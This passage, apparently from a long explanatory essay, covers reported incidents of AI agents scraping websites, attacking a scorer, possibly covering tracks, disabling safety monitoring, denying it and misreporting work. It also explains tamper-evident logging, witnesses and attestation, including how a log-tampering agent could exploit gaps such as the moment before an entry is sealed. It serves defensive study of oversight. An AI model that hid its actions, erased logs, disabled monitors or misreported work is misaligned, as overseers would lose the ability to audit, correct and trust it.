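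Outside records can also count in an agent's favour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the action. An attacker trying to do damage would be unlikely to use that mode, and Hugging Face knew the agents had used it without access to any of their reasoning.

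Hugging Face was less successful in working out the motive. It inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and said that this was an inference, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the first disclosure as the victim's view, which OpenAI later completed by naming its own models as the attacker. A counterparty's record is usually good evidence of what reached its systems but poor evidence of why. In the utility case, the controllers' list can show whether a stop command arrived, but only the firm's transcript could show the agent's reasoning about it.

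### An outside report and its headlines

Asymmetric Security had no transcripts. It published its initial findings on Monday 28 September and a more detailed report the following Thursday. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the firm traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites between March and 20 September, and that most of the data they collected was public. According to *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (The Indian Express, 2026), the investigation took 48 hours.

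Headlines said the agents "covered up tracks" or "covered their tracks". Yeni Şafak quotes Pippa Thompson, one of the firm's founders, as saying only that it was "possible" that the agents were deliberately using the tools to do this. They might instead have been working around the limits of a test.

Some of the strong language came from the journalists' sources. Smalley writes that the researchers said they had found evidence of tactics to erase records, and The Indian Express puts "deliberate subterfuge" in quotation marks in its description of the report. A firm can say that records became unavailable without knowing why, but headlines rarely include that distinction.

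An agent that needs an email address to register somewhere, and has none, may well take a temporary one, but an agent that wants to hide could do the same. The inbox may then delete itself simply because that is how the service works. If the finding is about as probable under either explanation, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it should hardly change anyone's opinion about intent. The deletion does make it harder to establish what the agents took, whatever their purpose.

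Other people probably hold records that could narrow this down:

| Question | Record that might answer it | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which pages did the agents request? | The sites' access logs | The 55 organisations |
| What did they look up through private accounts? | The account's history | The web-analysis service |
| What did the temporary inbox receive? | Copies of the messages sent to it | Whoever sent them |
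| Why did the agents choose these tools? | The reasoning in their transcripts | OpenAI |

Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, cites Zainab Ali Majid, another of Asymmetric's founders, making the same point about the last row. She says OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning, while the affected organisations have some of the other records. The claim that the agents deliberately covered their tracks can therefore be tested, but mostly by OpenAI, which the claim embarrasses. Even the reasoning would not be conclusive, since a model's account of itself may be inaccurate.

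It can be just as hard for outsiders to establish whose agent was involved. Transluce, a group that researches AI systems, found signs that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a U.S. Department of Education website. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the department's own reviews found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity on other government systems, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Anyone claiming that an agent erased its traces of such activity would have to identify the agent before investigators could check which of its logs are missing.

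Outsiders often have little evidence to examine. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 public incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. By its count, reported in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), half of the disclosures came more than 70 days after the incident began, and only 24 per cent fully explained the cause. Many ordinary logs expire well before 70 days, so an affected website's own records may be gone before it learns that it should check them, even if nobody erased them.

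### How well agents hide evidence now

In most known cases, the agents hid things badly. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes a case from a METR study of early 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR nevertheless concluded that agents at that time could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from a company actively investigating. It expected this to change, perhaps quickly.

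In October, Rein (2026) wrote for METR, in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, that current systems still seemed relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. The recent incidents had left a great deal of evidence in the agents' reasoning, logs and other records. One case he links to is OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

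This is useful evidence against assuming by default that an AI system can hide its actions perfectly. But Rein is describing incidents that people discovered, which would not include a well-hidden one. METR's earlier conclusion also concerned large operations, which leave traces in many places. Removing 40 minutes from a single log would be much easier for a pump agent, if its account had permission to delete entries.

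Later evidence is less reassuring. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in October two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work, and that one of them then falsely denied it. On 2 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Anyone judging an erasure claim in 2027 should therefore not assume that agents are still as clumsy as in July 2026. Rein advises treating an agent's transcript as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record it as carefully as any other critical part of security.

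## Keeping logs that show deletion and rewriting

When the utility's engineers found unbroken entry numbers in the pump agent's log, the state official replied that an agent able to delete entries could also renumber the rest. The official is right about ordinary logs, because anyone with full rights over the file can edit it without leaving visible signs. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries extra data that an examiner can recalculate, and the results no longer match if an entry has been changed or deleted. Software on the recorded machine can produce this data by itself. The data cannot prevent an agent from destroying the log, but it can help an examiner detect the destruction.

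### Six entries in a chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a second text that produces it too. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

F(n) = H(F(n−1) ‖ E(n))

Here E(n) is entry number n, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two parts end to end. F(0) is a fixed starting value.

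Suppose the pump agent writes six entries, each setting the speed of a pump: 60, 45, 0, 30, 40 and 60 per cent. Entry 3 stops the pump. A real hash function takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new speed and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, entry 1 gets the fingerprint 60. Entry 2 gives 7 × 60 + 45 = 465, so its fingerprint is 65. The two columns on the right show what an examiner calculates if somebody has changed entry 3 to 30 per cent or deleted it.

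| Entry | Speed | Fingerprint stored in the log | Recalculated with entry 3 changed to 30 | Recalculated with entry 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | 0 | 55 | 85 | none |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 85 |
| 5 | 40 | 45 | 15 | 35 |
| 6 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 05 |

Either way, the examiner's results don't match the stored fingerprints from the point of interference onwards. Nobody changed entry 4, but its stored fingerprint of 15 is correct only if a stop came just before it.

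The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing entry 4 from 30 to 20 as well would bring its fingerprint back to 15, and everything after it would match again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which the number of possible fingerprints is 78 digits long. Nobody has publicly found two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Because a hash chain's function is public, an agent with full rights can change entry 3 and recalculate every fingerprint after it. A better function doesn't prevent this. The altered log would be consistent and end in 65, so only someone who had already recorded the original final fingerprint, 75, could detect the change. This is one reason to send the latest fingerprint to outsiders.

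### Destroying the key after each entry

A secret key makes recalculation harder. A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint computed from both the log entry and a key, so nobody can produce the right one without the key. But the recording machine must hold the key to compute MACs, and an agent with full rights over the machine can read the key.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a solution in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a similar one the following year. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021), in *SealFS*, describe the idea that these schemes share. After each entry the machine puts the key through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and destroys the old key:

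seal(n) = MAC(K(n), E(n))

K(n+1) = G(K(n))

Here K(n) is the key for entry n, and G is the one-way function. Someone keeps a copy of the first key away from the machine, and an examiner can use it to work out every later key and check every seal. Anyone who steals K(4) from the machine can work out K(5) and K(6), but not K(3). Cryptographers call this property forward security.

Now suppose the agent takes full control when the machine has sealed entries 1 to 3 and is about to write entry 4. It finds K(4) in memory. It cannot change entry 2 unnoticed, because the new text would need a seal made with K(2), which no longer exists on the machine. It can still delete entries 1 to 3, and whether an examiner could tell depends on how the system protects the end of the log. From entry 4 onwards, the agent can write false entries with valid seals.

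An examiner who runs the check therefore has to find out when the takeover happened. As Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz point out, a log that passes the check does not prove that nobody broke in. The only sign of a takeover may be a log entry, such as one recording that the agent's account gained administrator rights. If the firm's log contained such an entry at 02:24, the state's examiners could rely on everything before it and would need other evidence for everything after.

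Seals don't help against spoofed entries like those in the Hugging Face transcripts. They would have been more useful for the agents' message board, where the investigators could not rule out deletions. If the store that held the board had sealed each message, the investigators could have checked whether anything posted before the agents took it over had changed or disappeared.

Whoever holds the first key can also forge the whole log. If the software firm keeps that key, the firm may accept the seals as evidence that its agent changed nothing, but an outsider must still trust the firm.

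### Protecting the end of the log

A log with its last entries cut off looks much like a log that stopped. Zhao and colleagues found that KennyLoggings, an earlier system that used a fresh key for each entry, did not protect against this kind of deletion. It stored all its seals in readable form next to the entries, so a shortened log could still pass the check.

Nitro, their own system, instead combines the seals into one running value in memory and overwrites it with each new entry. To pass off a log that ends at entry 2, the agent would need the running value from just after entry 2, which the machine has already overwritten. Nitro periodically saves the running value to the log, but encrypts it with a secret that the machine uses only once. The running value has 64 bits, so a guess would succeed about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Zhao and colleagues prove that doing much better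 than guessing would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

The saved values also help an examiner salvage a damaged log. QuickLog2, the older system that lost so many entries in the stress tests, keeps one value for the whole log. If an agent alters a single entry, the check fails for the whole log and doesn't show where the change is. With Nitro, the examiner recalculates the running value and looks for the last saved value that matches. If the machine saved a value after entry 2 and the agent later altered entry 3, entries 1 and 2 are still proven and only the later entries are in doubt.

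SealFS instead protects the end of the log with a very long random key. Before the system starts, an administrator generates the key and puts a copy on a USB drive, which is kept in a safe. The machine uses a fresh piece of the key for each entry and then overwrites that piece. An examiner who compares the two copies can see how much of the key the machine has used, and so how many entries there should be. The agent cannot restore the overwritten pieces to hide a deletion. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz call the overwriting arguably the weakest point of their design, because on modern disks it is hard to be sure that old data is gone.

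Logs that show deletion don't preserve the deleted entries. If an agent wipes the whole log, the examiner can prove to the official that entries were erased, but not what they contained or who erased them. Preserving the entries requires storage that the machine can add to but not rewrite, and Zhao and colleagues suggest combining such storage with logs that show deletion.

### Regular empty entries and a closing entry

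A gap in the sequence numbers shows that an entry is missing, but the pump agent gave only a few commands an hour, so 40 minutes without a command might be normal. Engineers can remove this ambiguity by having the logging program write an entry at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. Each of these entries has a number, a time and a seal, like any other. If one is missing, either the program stopped or could not store its entries, or somebody removed them.

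The interval between scheduled entries limits how long recording can stop without anyone noticing. If an empty entry is due every minute, any interruption longer than a minute misses at least one. If the examiner accepts entries up to five seconds late, the limit rises to 65 seconds.

The number of missing entries also gives the approximate length of a gap. If n empty entries in a row are missing and the interval is d, recording was down for at least (n − 1) × d, the time from the first missing entry to the last, and at most (n + 1) × d, the time between the surviving entries on either side. The results below are for the utility's gap from 02:10 to 02:50, with entries due on the hour and at each interval after it.

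| Interval | Empty entries per day | Longest interruption that could go unnoticed | Empty entries missing from the gap | Length of the gap they imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | Just under 15 minutes | 3 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | Just under 1 minute | 39 | 38 to 40 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | Just under 10 seconds | 239 | 39 minutes 40 seconds to 40 minutes |

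One entry a minute seems enough for the pump agent, and it adds only 1,440 lines a day. The researchers' own Linux server wrote more than 100,000 log lines a day, so the extra entries would have added less than 1.5 per cent.

The limit holds only if the program that records the agent's commands also writes the empty entries, because a separate timer would keep writing them while the recorder was down. Including a count of the events the program discarded is also useful, so that an overload is not mistaken for inactivity.

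An agent with full rights can defeat the arrangement from the moment it takes over by sealing empty entries instead of recording real events. The seals also prove the order of entries, not their times. If the key changes with each entry, an agent that holds the current key at 02:50 could seal new entries bearing earlier times. Changing the key at set times prevents this, because the machine no longer has the 02:15 key at 02:50. *Forward Secure Sealing*, part of the documentation for Ghaf, a platform that runs parts of a computer as separate virtual machines, describes a system that seals its journal at set intervals, by default every 15 minutes. But entries written since the last seal are unprotected. If the last seal was at 02:15 and the agent took over at 02:24, it could rewrite nine minutes of entries. A system can seal both each entry and each period.

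In *Accountability of Things*, Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) describe a scheme for large numbers of small devices that dates changes more precisely. It divides each hour into slots of less than a second and calculates check data for each slot. If an hour's entries later fail to match the check data, an examiner can see which slots have changed. The check data takes about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, regardless of the number of entries, but a trusted outside party has to store it.

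When the logging program shuts down normally, it writes a sealed closing entry with the time and the total number of entries. If the log stops without one, the program crashed, the machine lost power, or somebody cut off the end. An agent that took over at entry 4 can write a closing entry, but only as entry 4 or later, because it doesn't have the keys for earlier entries.

*SealFSv2* (Guardiola-Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador, 2022) describes the newer version of SealFS, which achieves something similar by counting. It draws several keys from each piece of the random key, and at shutdown it adds dummy entries until the total number of entries is a multiple of the number of keys per piece. With 64 keys per piece, a log of 41,203 entries would get 13 dummies, to make 41,216. A total that is not a multiple of 64 means that the log did not close properly.

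A failed check needs weighing like any other finding, because a crash can cause one too. SealFS protects its files in several steps, and a power cut between two of them can leave a log that fails. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz write that such a crash is indistinguishable from an attack. They offer a setting that shortens the period of risk by waiting for the disk at every step, but it slows writing dramatically. The official could easily take a failed check as proof that the agent attacked the log, so the firm should know how often its own logs fail after ordinary crashes.

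### The moment before the seal

A log entry always gets its seal slightly after the event it records. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, reports that on ordinary Linux systems entries wait in memory for a few hundred milliseconds before they reach storage. An agent that gains full rights in that time can delete the entries that show how it did so, and neither a seal nor a copy elsewhere will reveal the deletion.

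A program can gain those rights before the logger has recorded its actions. Mishra and Sekar timed programs that exploit three recent flaws in Linux, and all finished within 15 milliseconds. The delay in eAudit, the fast recorder without seals that Zhao and colleagues also tested, is closer to 100 milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar found that it could grow to several seconds on a lightly loaded machine, and the software firm's server was probably lightly loaded at two in the morning. Their own system, WinSeal, cut the delay to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a peak below 10.

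Nitro seals each entry as part of handling the event and immediately replaces the key. Zhao and colleagues assume that this takes less time than any takeover. The sealed entry may wait in memory for about a second before it reaches the disk. An agent that took over during that second could destroy the entry, but the running value would no longer match the log.

The delay matters most for a claim that the agent hid its own break-in, because the decisive entries may be the last few before the takeover. It matters little to the official's claim, because even a delay of several seconds could not account for 40 minutes of missing records.

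### What the recent systems cost

The developers of these systems measured the costs themselves, on different machines and with different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| System | What it protects | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| SealFS (2021) | Any log file in a chosen folder | A 100-byte entry takes 0.012 milliseconds instead of 0.003; roughly ten times as long as normal at worst |
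| SealFSv2 (2022) | The same | Less than eight times as long as normal in realistic conditions; one to two thirds less data written per second |
| Nitro (2025) | Events in the operating system | 10 to 25 times faster than earlier systems under stress, 2 to 10 times in everyday programs |
| WinSeal | Events in the operating system | Slows demanding programs by 15 per cent in total, or 9.5 per cent without seals |

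An entry that takes ten times as long to write adds only a small fraction of a millisecond, too little to affect the pump agent. Checking is fast too. SealFS verified a hundred log files with 150,000 sealed records in about a second. A 32-gigabyte USB drive holds enough random key to last the researchers' own server about 14 years, or a very busy data-processing system just over one year. SealFSv2 extends this to decades by drawing many keys from each piece of the random key.

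SealFS would probably be more useful for the pump agent, because the firm could put the agent's transcript in the protected folder without changing the program that writes it. Nitro and WinSeal record requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. These records show what the agent's commands did on the server, but not the text of its reasoning.

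When Zhao and colleagues added seals to eAudit without redesigning it, it lost far more data in the stress tests and used about six times as much extra processor time. A firm that adds seals to an existing recorder might therefore create gaps that someone later calls an erasure. The firm should test the sealed recorder at the heaviest load it expects before relying on it.

In older designs, a single lost entry also leaves an examiner unable to verify the rest, because each key or running value depends on all the entries before it. WinSeal avoids this by giving each entry a sequence number and deriving its key from that number. If entry 3 is lost through overload, the examiner can still verify entries 4, 5 and 6, and can see that exactly one is missing.

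### What attestation adds

These designs all assume that the machine was running the sealing software. An examiner can check this with an attestation, a signed statement from a hardware component about which software a machine was running. Many servers contain a small security chip called a trusted platform module, separate from the main processor. As the machine starts, each program takes the fingerprint of the next one before starting it, and the chip adds the fingerprint to its own hash chain. Software can extend this chain but cannot rewind it without restarting the machine. On request, the chip signs the latest value with a key it does not release. The examiner sends a new random number with each request so that nobody can answer with an old statement.

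Suppose the official claims that the agent replaced the firm's logging program with one that left out the agent's commands. Restarting the server with a different program would have changed the chip's value. If a signed statement from 02:55 matches the approved software, and the server's start times show no restart that night, the claim is much harder to defend.

The statement usually covers only what the machine loaded at startup. An agent that altered the logging program in memory afterwards might leave the value unchanged. The approved program may also have a bug, or a setting that leaves out the events in question. A full disk at 02:10 would stop the log without affecting the attestation. The statement also does not show that any entry is true.

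Hardware can also keep the keys away from the agent. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, suggest generating the long random key for SealFS in a separate security module. They assume an attacker may control everything on the machine except the secrets inside the module. They prefer a separate device to the protected areas inside ordinary processors because these areas share circuits with the rest of the system, and researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on all the main types. A separate module is slower, but this matters little for a log with a few entries an hour.

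Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat its attestation hardware, so the hardware protects better against an AI agent than against the machine's owner. The software firm could use attestation to answer the official's charge that the agent replaced the logging program, but not a charge that the firm's own staff replaced it.

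## Placing copies and witnesses outside the operator's control

A sealed log can show that entries are missing but cannot restore them. That requires an off-site copy, sent promptly to a machine where the recorded system cannot change or delete anything. If the software firm in the utility case had kept one, its engineers could have compared it with the agent's log on the first morning. If the copy had contained entries from 02:10 to 02:50 that the log lacked, it would have proved a deletion and supplied the missing text. If the copy had the same gap, either the recorder had stopped or something had blocked the sending during those 40 minutes. The official's claim would then be about the sending program or the network, which have their own records.

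### Keeping the copy out of reach

With one-way sending, the receiving machine accepts new entries but gives the sender no command to change or remove old ones. Ordinary software can enforce this, though a flaw in that software could let the sender change or remove them anyway. A stricter method is a data diode, a link with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so that nothing can physically travel back. Because the sender never learns whether an entry arrived, entries need numbers so that the receiver can detect which are missing. Sending each entry twice makes a loss less likely.

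The copy also needs its own passwords and administrators. Many companies let staff log in to every machine through one central system, and an agent that takes over an administrator's account there can reach the copy as easily as the original. If the pump agent's server holds a password that allows more than adding entries on the receiving machine, the agent could use it as the Claude model did in Anthropic's January incident, and keeping the copy at a distant site would not protect it.

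Storage that blocks deletion protects the copy even from its administrators. Cloud companies sell storage in which the customer sets a retention period, and the service rejects every request to change or delete the data until the period ends. Such services may also offer a weaker setting that lets an administrator with a special permission lift the block, so an examiner should ask which setting applied that night. If disclosures are as slow as those Manifold Security counted, a 30-day period would often end before anybody knew to look. A year is safer, but during that year the firm cannot remove personal data that got into a transcript by mistake, which may breach privacy law.

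A log entry exists only on the server until it is copied elsewhere. If the server sends its entries once a minute, an agent that gains full rights 30 seconds after a transfer can destroy the last 30 seconds of records. Sending each entry immediately cuts the possible loss to a fraction of a second of records on a good connection. But connections fail, and Koisser and Sadeghi point out that a stable one is especially hard to guarantee when the attacker may control the sending machine. In their scheme, a hash chain covers the entries still waiting to be sent. If somebody changes those entries, the chain no longer matches when the connection returns, and the receiver notes which entries are affected.

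The receiving machine can also raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. If the logging program had been set to send it an empty entry every minute, two would have been missing by 02:12, thirteen minutes before the pumps failed. An engineer might then have looked at the server while the agent was still running.

### Who should hold the copy

If the agent is the only suspect, the firm can run the receiving machine itself, as long as the accounts there are separate. But the official may also suspect the firm, which might have to pay for damage its agent caused and could prefer a missing log to an incriminating one. A copy under the firm's control doesn't remove that suspicion, because the firm's staff could have chosen the weaker setting and then edited the copy.

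Koisser and Sadeghi have a trusted outsider, which they call a log notary, protect a device's log, and suggest the device's manufacturer or a regulator for the role. In the utility case the manufacturer would be the software firm, which leaves the regulator. The utility could also hold the copy, though it has reasons to blame the firm. A commercial records company has no stake in the failure but may want to please whoever pays it, so the firm and the utility should probably appoint and pay it jointly.

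The firm may reasonably object that transcripts contain customers' data and trade secrets. It can encrypt the copy before sending it, so that the holder cannot read it. Someone else, such as a lawyer acting for both sides, must also have the key. Otherwise the firm could make the copy useless by losing the key.

An outsider can review evidence without holding a copy of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR states that its conclusions did not change while the company checked the text. METR also calls the review relatively lightweight and expects different terms in future. Such a review can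 find weak reasoning in the operator's report but is unlikely to find a record that the operator left out.

### A fingerprint of the whole log

An outsider who only needs to detect changes can keep a fingerprint of the whole log instead of a copy. The last fingerprint in a hash chain would work, but checking an early entry against it would require working through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs.

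Take a log of eight entries. The logging program calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair, one for each group of four, and finally one for all eight:

F(1–8) = H(F(1–4) ‖ F(5–8))

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm gives the examiner the entry and the fingerprints F(4), F(1–2) and F(5–8). The examiner calculates F(3) from the entry, combines it with F(4) to get F(3–4), combines that with F(1–2) to get F(1–4), and combines that with F(5–8) to get the fingerprint of the whole log. If the result matches the fingerprint the firm published earlier, the entry was in the log at that time. The examiner doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so 16 are enough for a log of 41,203 entries.

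An outsider can also use the tree to check that a log has only been added to. Suppose the outsider recorded F(1–4) when the log had four entries. Once it has eight, the firm sends F(5–8), and the outsider checks that combining it with F(1–4) gives the new F(1–8). If the firm has altered or removed any of the first four entries, it cannot in practice find a value for F(5–8) that makes the result match.

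Publishing fingerprints does not stop a dishonest firm from keeping two logs. The firm could show the state's examiners one in which the agent did nothing after 02:09, and show the utility's engineers another in which the utility's own staff sent a stop command. Each log would pass every check. The examiners and engineers would discover the deception only if they compared fingerprints, which they may have no reason to do. Cryptographers call this a split-view attack.

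A witness is an independent party that signs the current state of a log, so that nobody can later replace it unnoticed. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, describe a procedure for witnesses that would work like this for the software firm:

1. At regular intervals the firm sends every witness a checkpoint, which contains the fingerprint of the whole log, the number of entries, the time and the firm's signature.
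2. Each witness that is online checks the signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it already holds.
3. The firm sends back a short proof that the new log is the old one with entries added at the end.
4. If the proof is correct, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can pass both checkpoints to an investigator. Both carry the firm's signature, so the firm would find it hard to deny them.
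5. An examiner asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints, and each witness signs the ones it sends. The examiner accepts the newest checkpoint that enough witnesses have signed, and can then check any entry against it.

The witnesses do not read the log or communicate with one another. A checkpoint takes 112 bytes, so a witness that stored one every minute for a year would need about 59 megabytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the procedure with a delay of a tenth of a second on every message. New checkpoints reached enough witnesses in less than half a second in two of their three settings. In the third, where witnesses were few and often offline, it took about three seconds.

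With checkpoints every five minutes, the official could no longer claim that the agent had deleted entries and renumbered the rest. Suppose the 02:20 checkpoint covers 41,260 entries, but the log the engineers open in the morning has only 41,203 up to that time. Then 57 entries are missing. If every checkpoint from 02:10 to 02:45 shows 41,203 entries, the agent could have removed only entries less than five minutes old, and would have had to do so before every checkpoint for 40 minutes. The firm can test that possibility by finding out whether the recorder was running.

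### How many witnesses must sign

A single honest witness would prevent a split view if everybody used it, but then everybody would have to trust that witness. The alternative is to have n witnesses and accept a checkpoint only if k of them have signed it.

Suppose the firm tries to get two conflicting logs accepted. Each needs k signatures, 2k in all, but there are only n witnesses. At least 2k − n of them must therefore have signed both. An honest witness never does this, because the second log would fail the proof in step 3. The firm can succeed only if all the shared signers are dishonest, so a split view is impossible if

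2k − n > d

where d is the number of dishonest witnesses. With seven witnesses and five signatures required, any two accepted logs share at least three signers. If two witnesses are dishonest, the third shared signer is honest and would have refused. The table gives the result for other numbers.

| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Fewest signers that two conflicting logs share | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Or absent witnesses tolerated |
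|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With seven witnesses, requiring signatures from only a bare majority fails if one witness is dishonest. Requiring all seven signatures protects against up to six dishonest witnesses, but one broken computer then stops the arrangement.

The last two columns are alternatives. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the arrangement tolerates two dishonest witnesses or two absent ones, but not both at once, because dishonest witnesses may refuse to sign anything. Suppose each witness is online 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least five of the seven will be online about 99.6 per cent of the time. If two refuse to sign, the other five must all be online, which happens about 77 per cent of the time. Refusals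 delay an examiner but do not cause a false log to be accepted. Meiklejohn and colleagues reach the same limit in a more general form and consider it unrealistic to assume that witnesses are always online. In their simulations, at most a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest, and in two settings only an eighth.

The rule counts witnesses but does not ensure that they are independent. If three of the seven rent machines from the same cloud company, one intruder there could control all three, one more than the arrangement tolerates. Organisations that run their own logs can witness for one another. An examiner may also require a particular witness's signature, such as that of a university the official trusts, but can then accept nothing while the university's machine is down.

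Everyone must also use the same list of witnesses. If the firm gives the state's examiners one list of seven and the utility another, the two logs need not share any signers. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove their result only for people who use the same list, and leave replacing witnesses to later research. The contract between the firm and the utility could name the witnesses, and the state could publish the list.

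Witness groups can be larger. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) reports a prototype in which more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds. Corrupting enough of them would be hard, but they have to cooperate to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues dropped that requirement to make their procedure easier to introduce, and noted in 2020 that almost nobody was using any system for comparing views of a log. A pump agent's log would probably need only a handful of witnesses.

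### What a signed fingerprint leaves open

Only fingerprints have to leave the firm, so witnesses can protect a log whose contents are secret. A fingerprint can still reveal something if the entry is short and predictable. Anyone who holds the fingerprint of a command that sets a pump's speed could calculate the fingerprint of the command for every possible speed and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before taking its fingerprint prevents this. The witnesses still learn how many entries the firm writes and when, which might matter if the firm doesn't want competitors to know how busy its agents are.

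A signed fingerprint shows that an entry has not changed since the witnesses signed, but the entry may have been false from the start. The agents in the Hugging Face attack forged entries as they wrote them, and a witness would have signed the fingerprint of those entries like any others. In an experiment reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI agents had no way of tampering with their logs but still misreported their work. They described code that broke the rules as compliant in 22 per cent of reports, and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33 per cent of solutions. An unaltered copy of such a report would be useful as an accurate record of what the agent wrote, but not of what it did.

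The firm could also cheat from the beginning, by keeping the real log to itself and sending the witnesses fingerprints of an invented one. Nobody would see two versions, because only the invented one would be public. But the firm would have to write the false entries before each checkpoint, without knowing that the pumps would fail at 02:25 or what story it would need. Witnesses therefore make it much harder to invent a log after an accident, when the firm would have the most reason to do it.

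A fingerprint also doesn't show that a log is complete, since an event that nobody recorded leaves nothing to sign. One remedy is to place a small program between the agent and its tools that records each command before letting it through. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that such a check before each action added less than ten milliseconds and also produced tamper-evident records. According to the same paper, the products that companies commonly use to observe their agents do nothing to protect the integrity of the records. The recording program covers only the commands that pass through it, so an agent that found another route to the pumps would leave no entry.

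The pump controllers could close that route by refusing any command without proof that witnesses have signed its log entry. Similarly, under the 2015 proposal for large groups of witnesses, nobody accepts a statement until the witnesses have signed it. Commands would then take perhaps a second longer, and the agent could not adjust the pumps when too many witnesses were offline. During those periods, the utility would need another way to run the pumps, with its own log.

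### Records that the other party keeps

A counterparty keeps its own record whether or not the operator cooperates. The controllers' list was the most conclusive record in the utility case because neither the agent nor the firm could write to it. Hugging Face's logs showed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But both records were useful partly by luck. The controllers, for example, might have kept only the last hour of commands.

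Before any incident, the utility can set the controllers to keep a year of commands, or have them send the list to a computer that does. It can check the controllers' clock against the firm's every day. It can also require the firm to number each command, so that the same number appears in the agent's log and in the controllers' list. An engineer can then check in minutes whether every command in each record also appears in the other.

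Koisser and Sadeghi also let the other party get a receipt. When two machines deal with each other, the recorded machine writes a log entry and sends its fingerprint to the notary. Once an hour the notary combines all the fingerprints into a tree and publishes the one at the top. The other machine can then request its receipt, the short list of fingerprints connecting that entry to the published one. If someone later destroys the whole log, the receipt still proves that the entry was in it. The other machine also received the full text of the entry, so it can show what the entry said. Koisser and Sadeghi report that a single server can process about 700,000 entries a second, enough for many utilities. Each machine can hold receipts for the other's entries, so the firm could also prove what the utility's equipment had recorded.

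Everyone who relies on these receipts must trust the notary, which the scheme assumes to be honest. Witnesses could sign the notary's hourly fingerprints for people who don't want to trust the notary.

A counterparty can lie as well. A night engineer at the utility who stopped the pumps by mistake would have a motive to add a false command to the controllers' list. The firm would answer with its own log, whose fingerprints the witnesses signed before the failure. Counterparties also see only what reaches them, so a stop command that the agent planned but never sent would appear only in the transcript. An agent that works alone on one machine, writing a report or analysing data, may have no counterparty.

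### How audits change what the agent hides

The firm might respond to the failure by checking its agents' transcripts more often, but Gans and Holden (2026) warn in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that this can leave the remaining violations better hidden. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued their working paper in October, and it has not been peer reviewed. It presents a mathematical model of an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and how much effort to put into concealment. The provider sets the frequency of audits and the penalty, which it writes into the agent's training objective.

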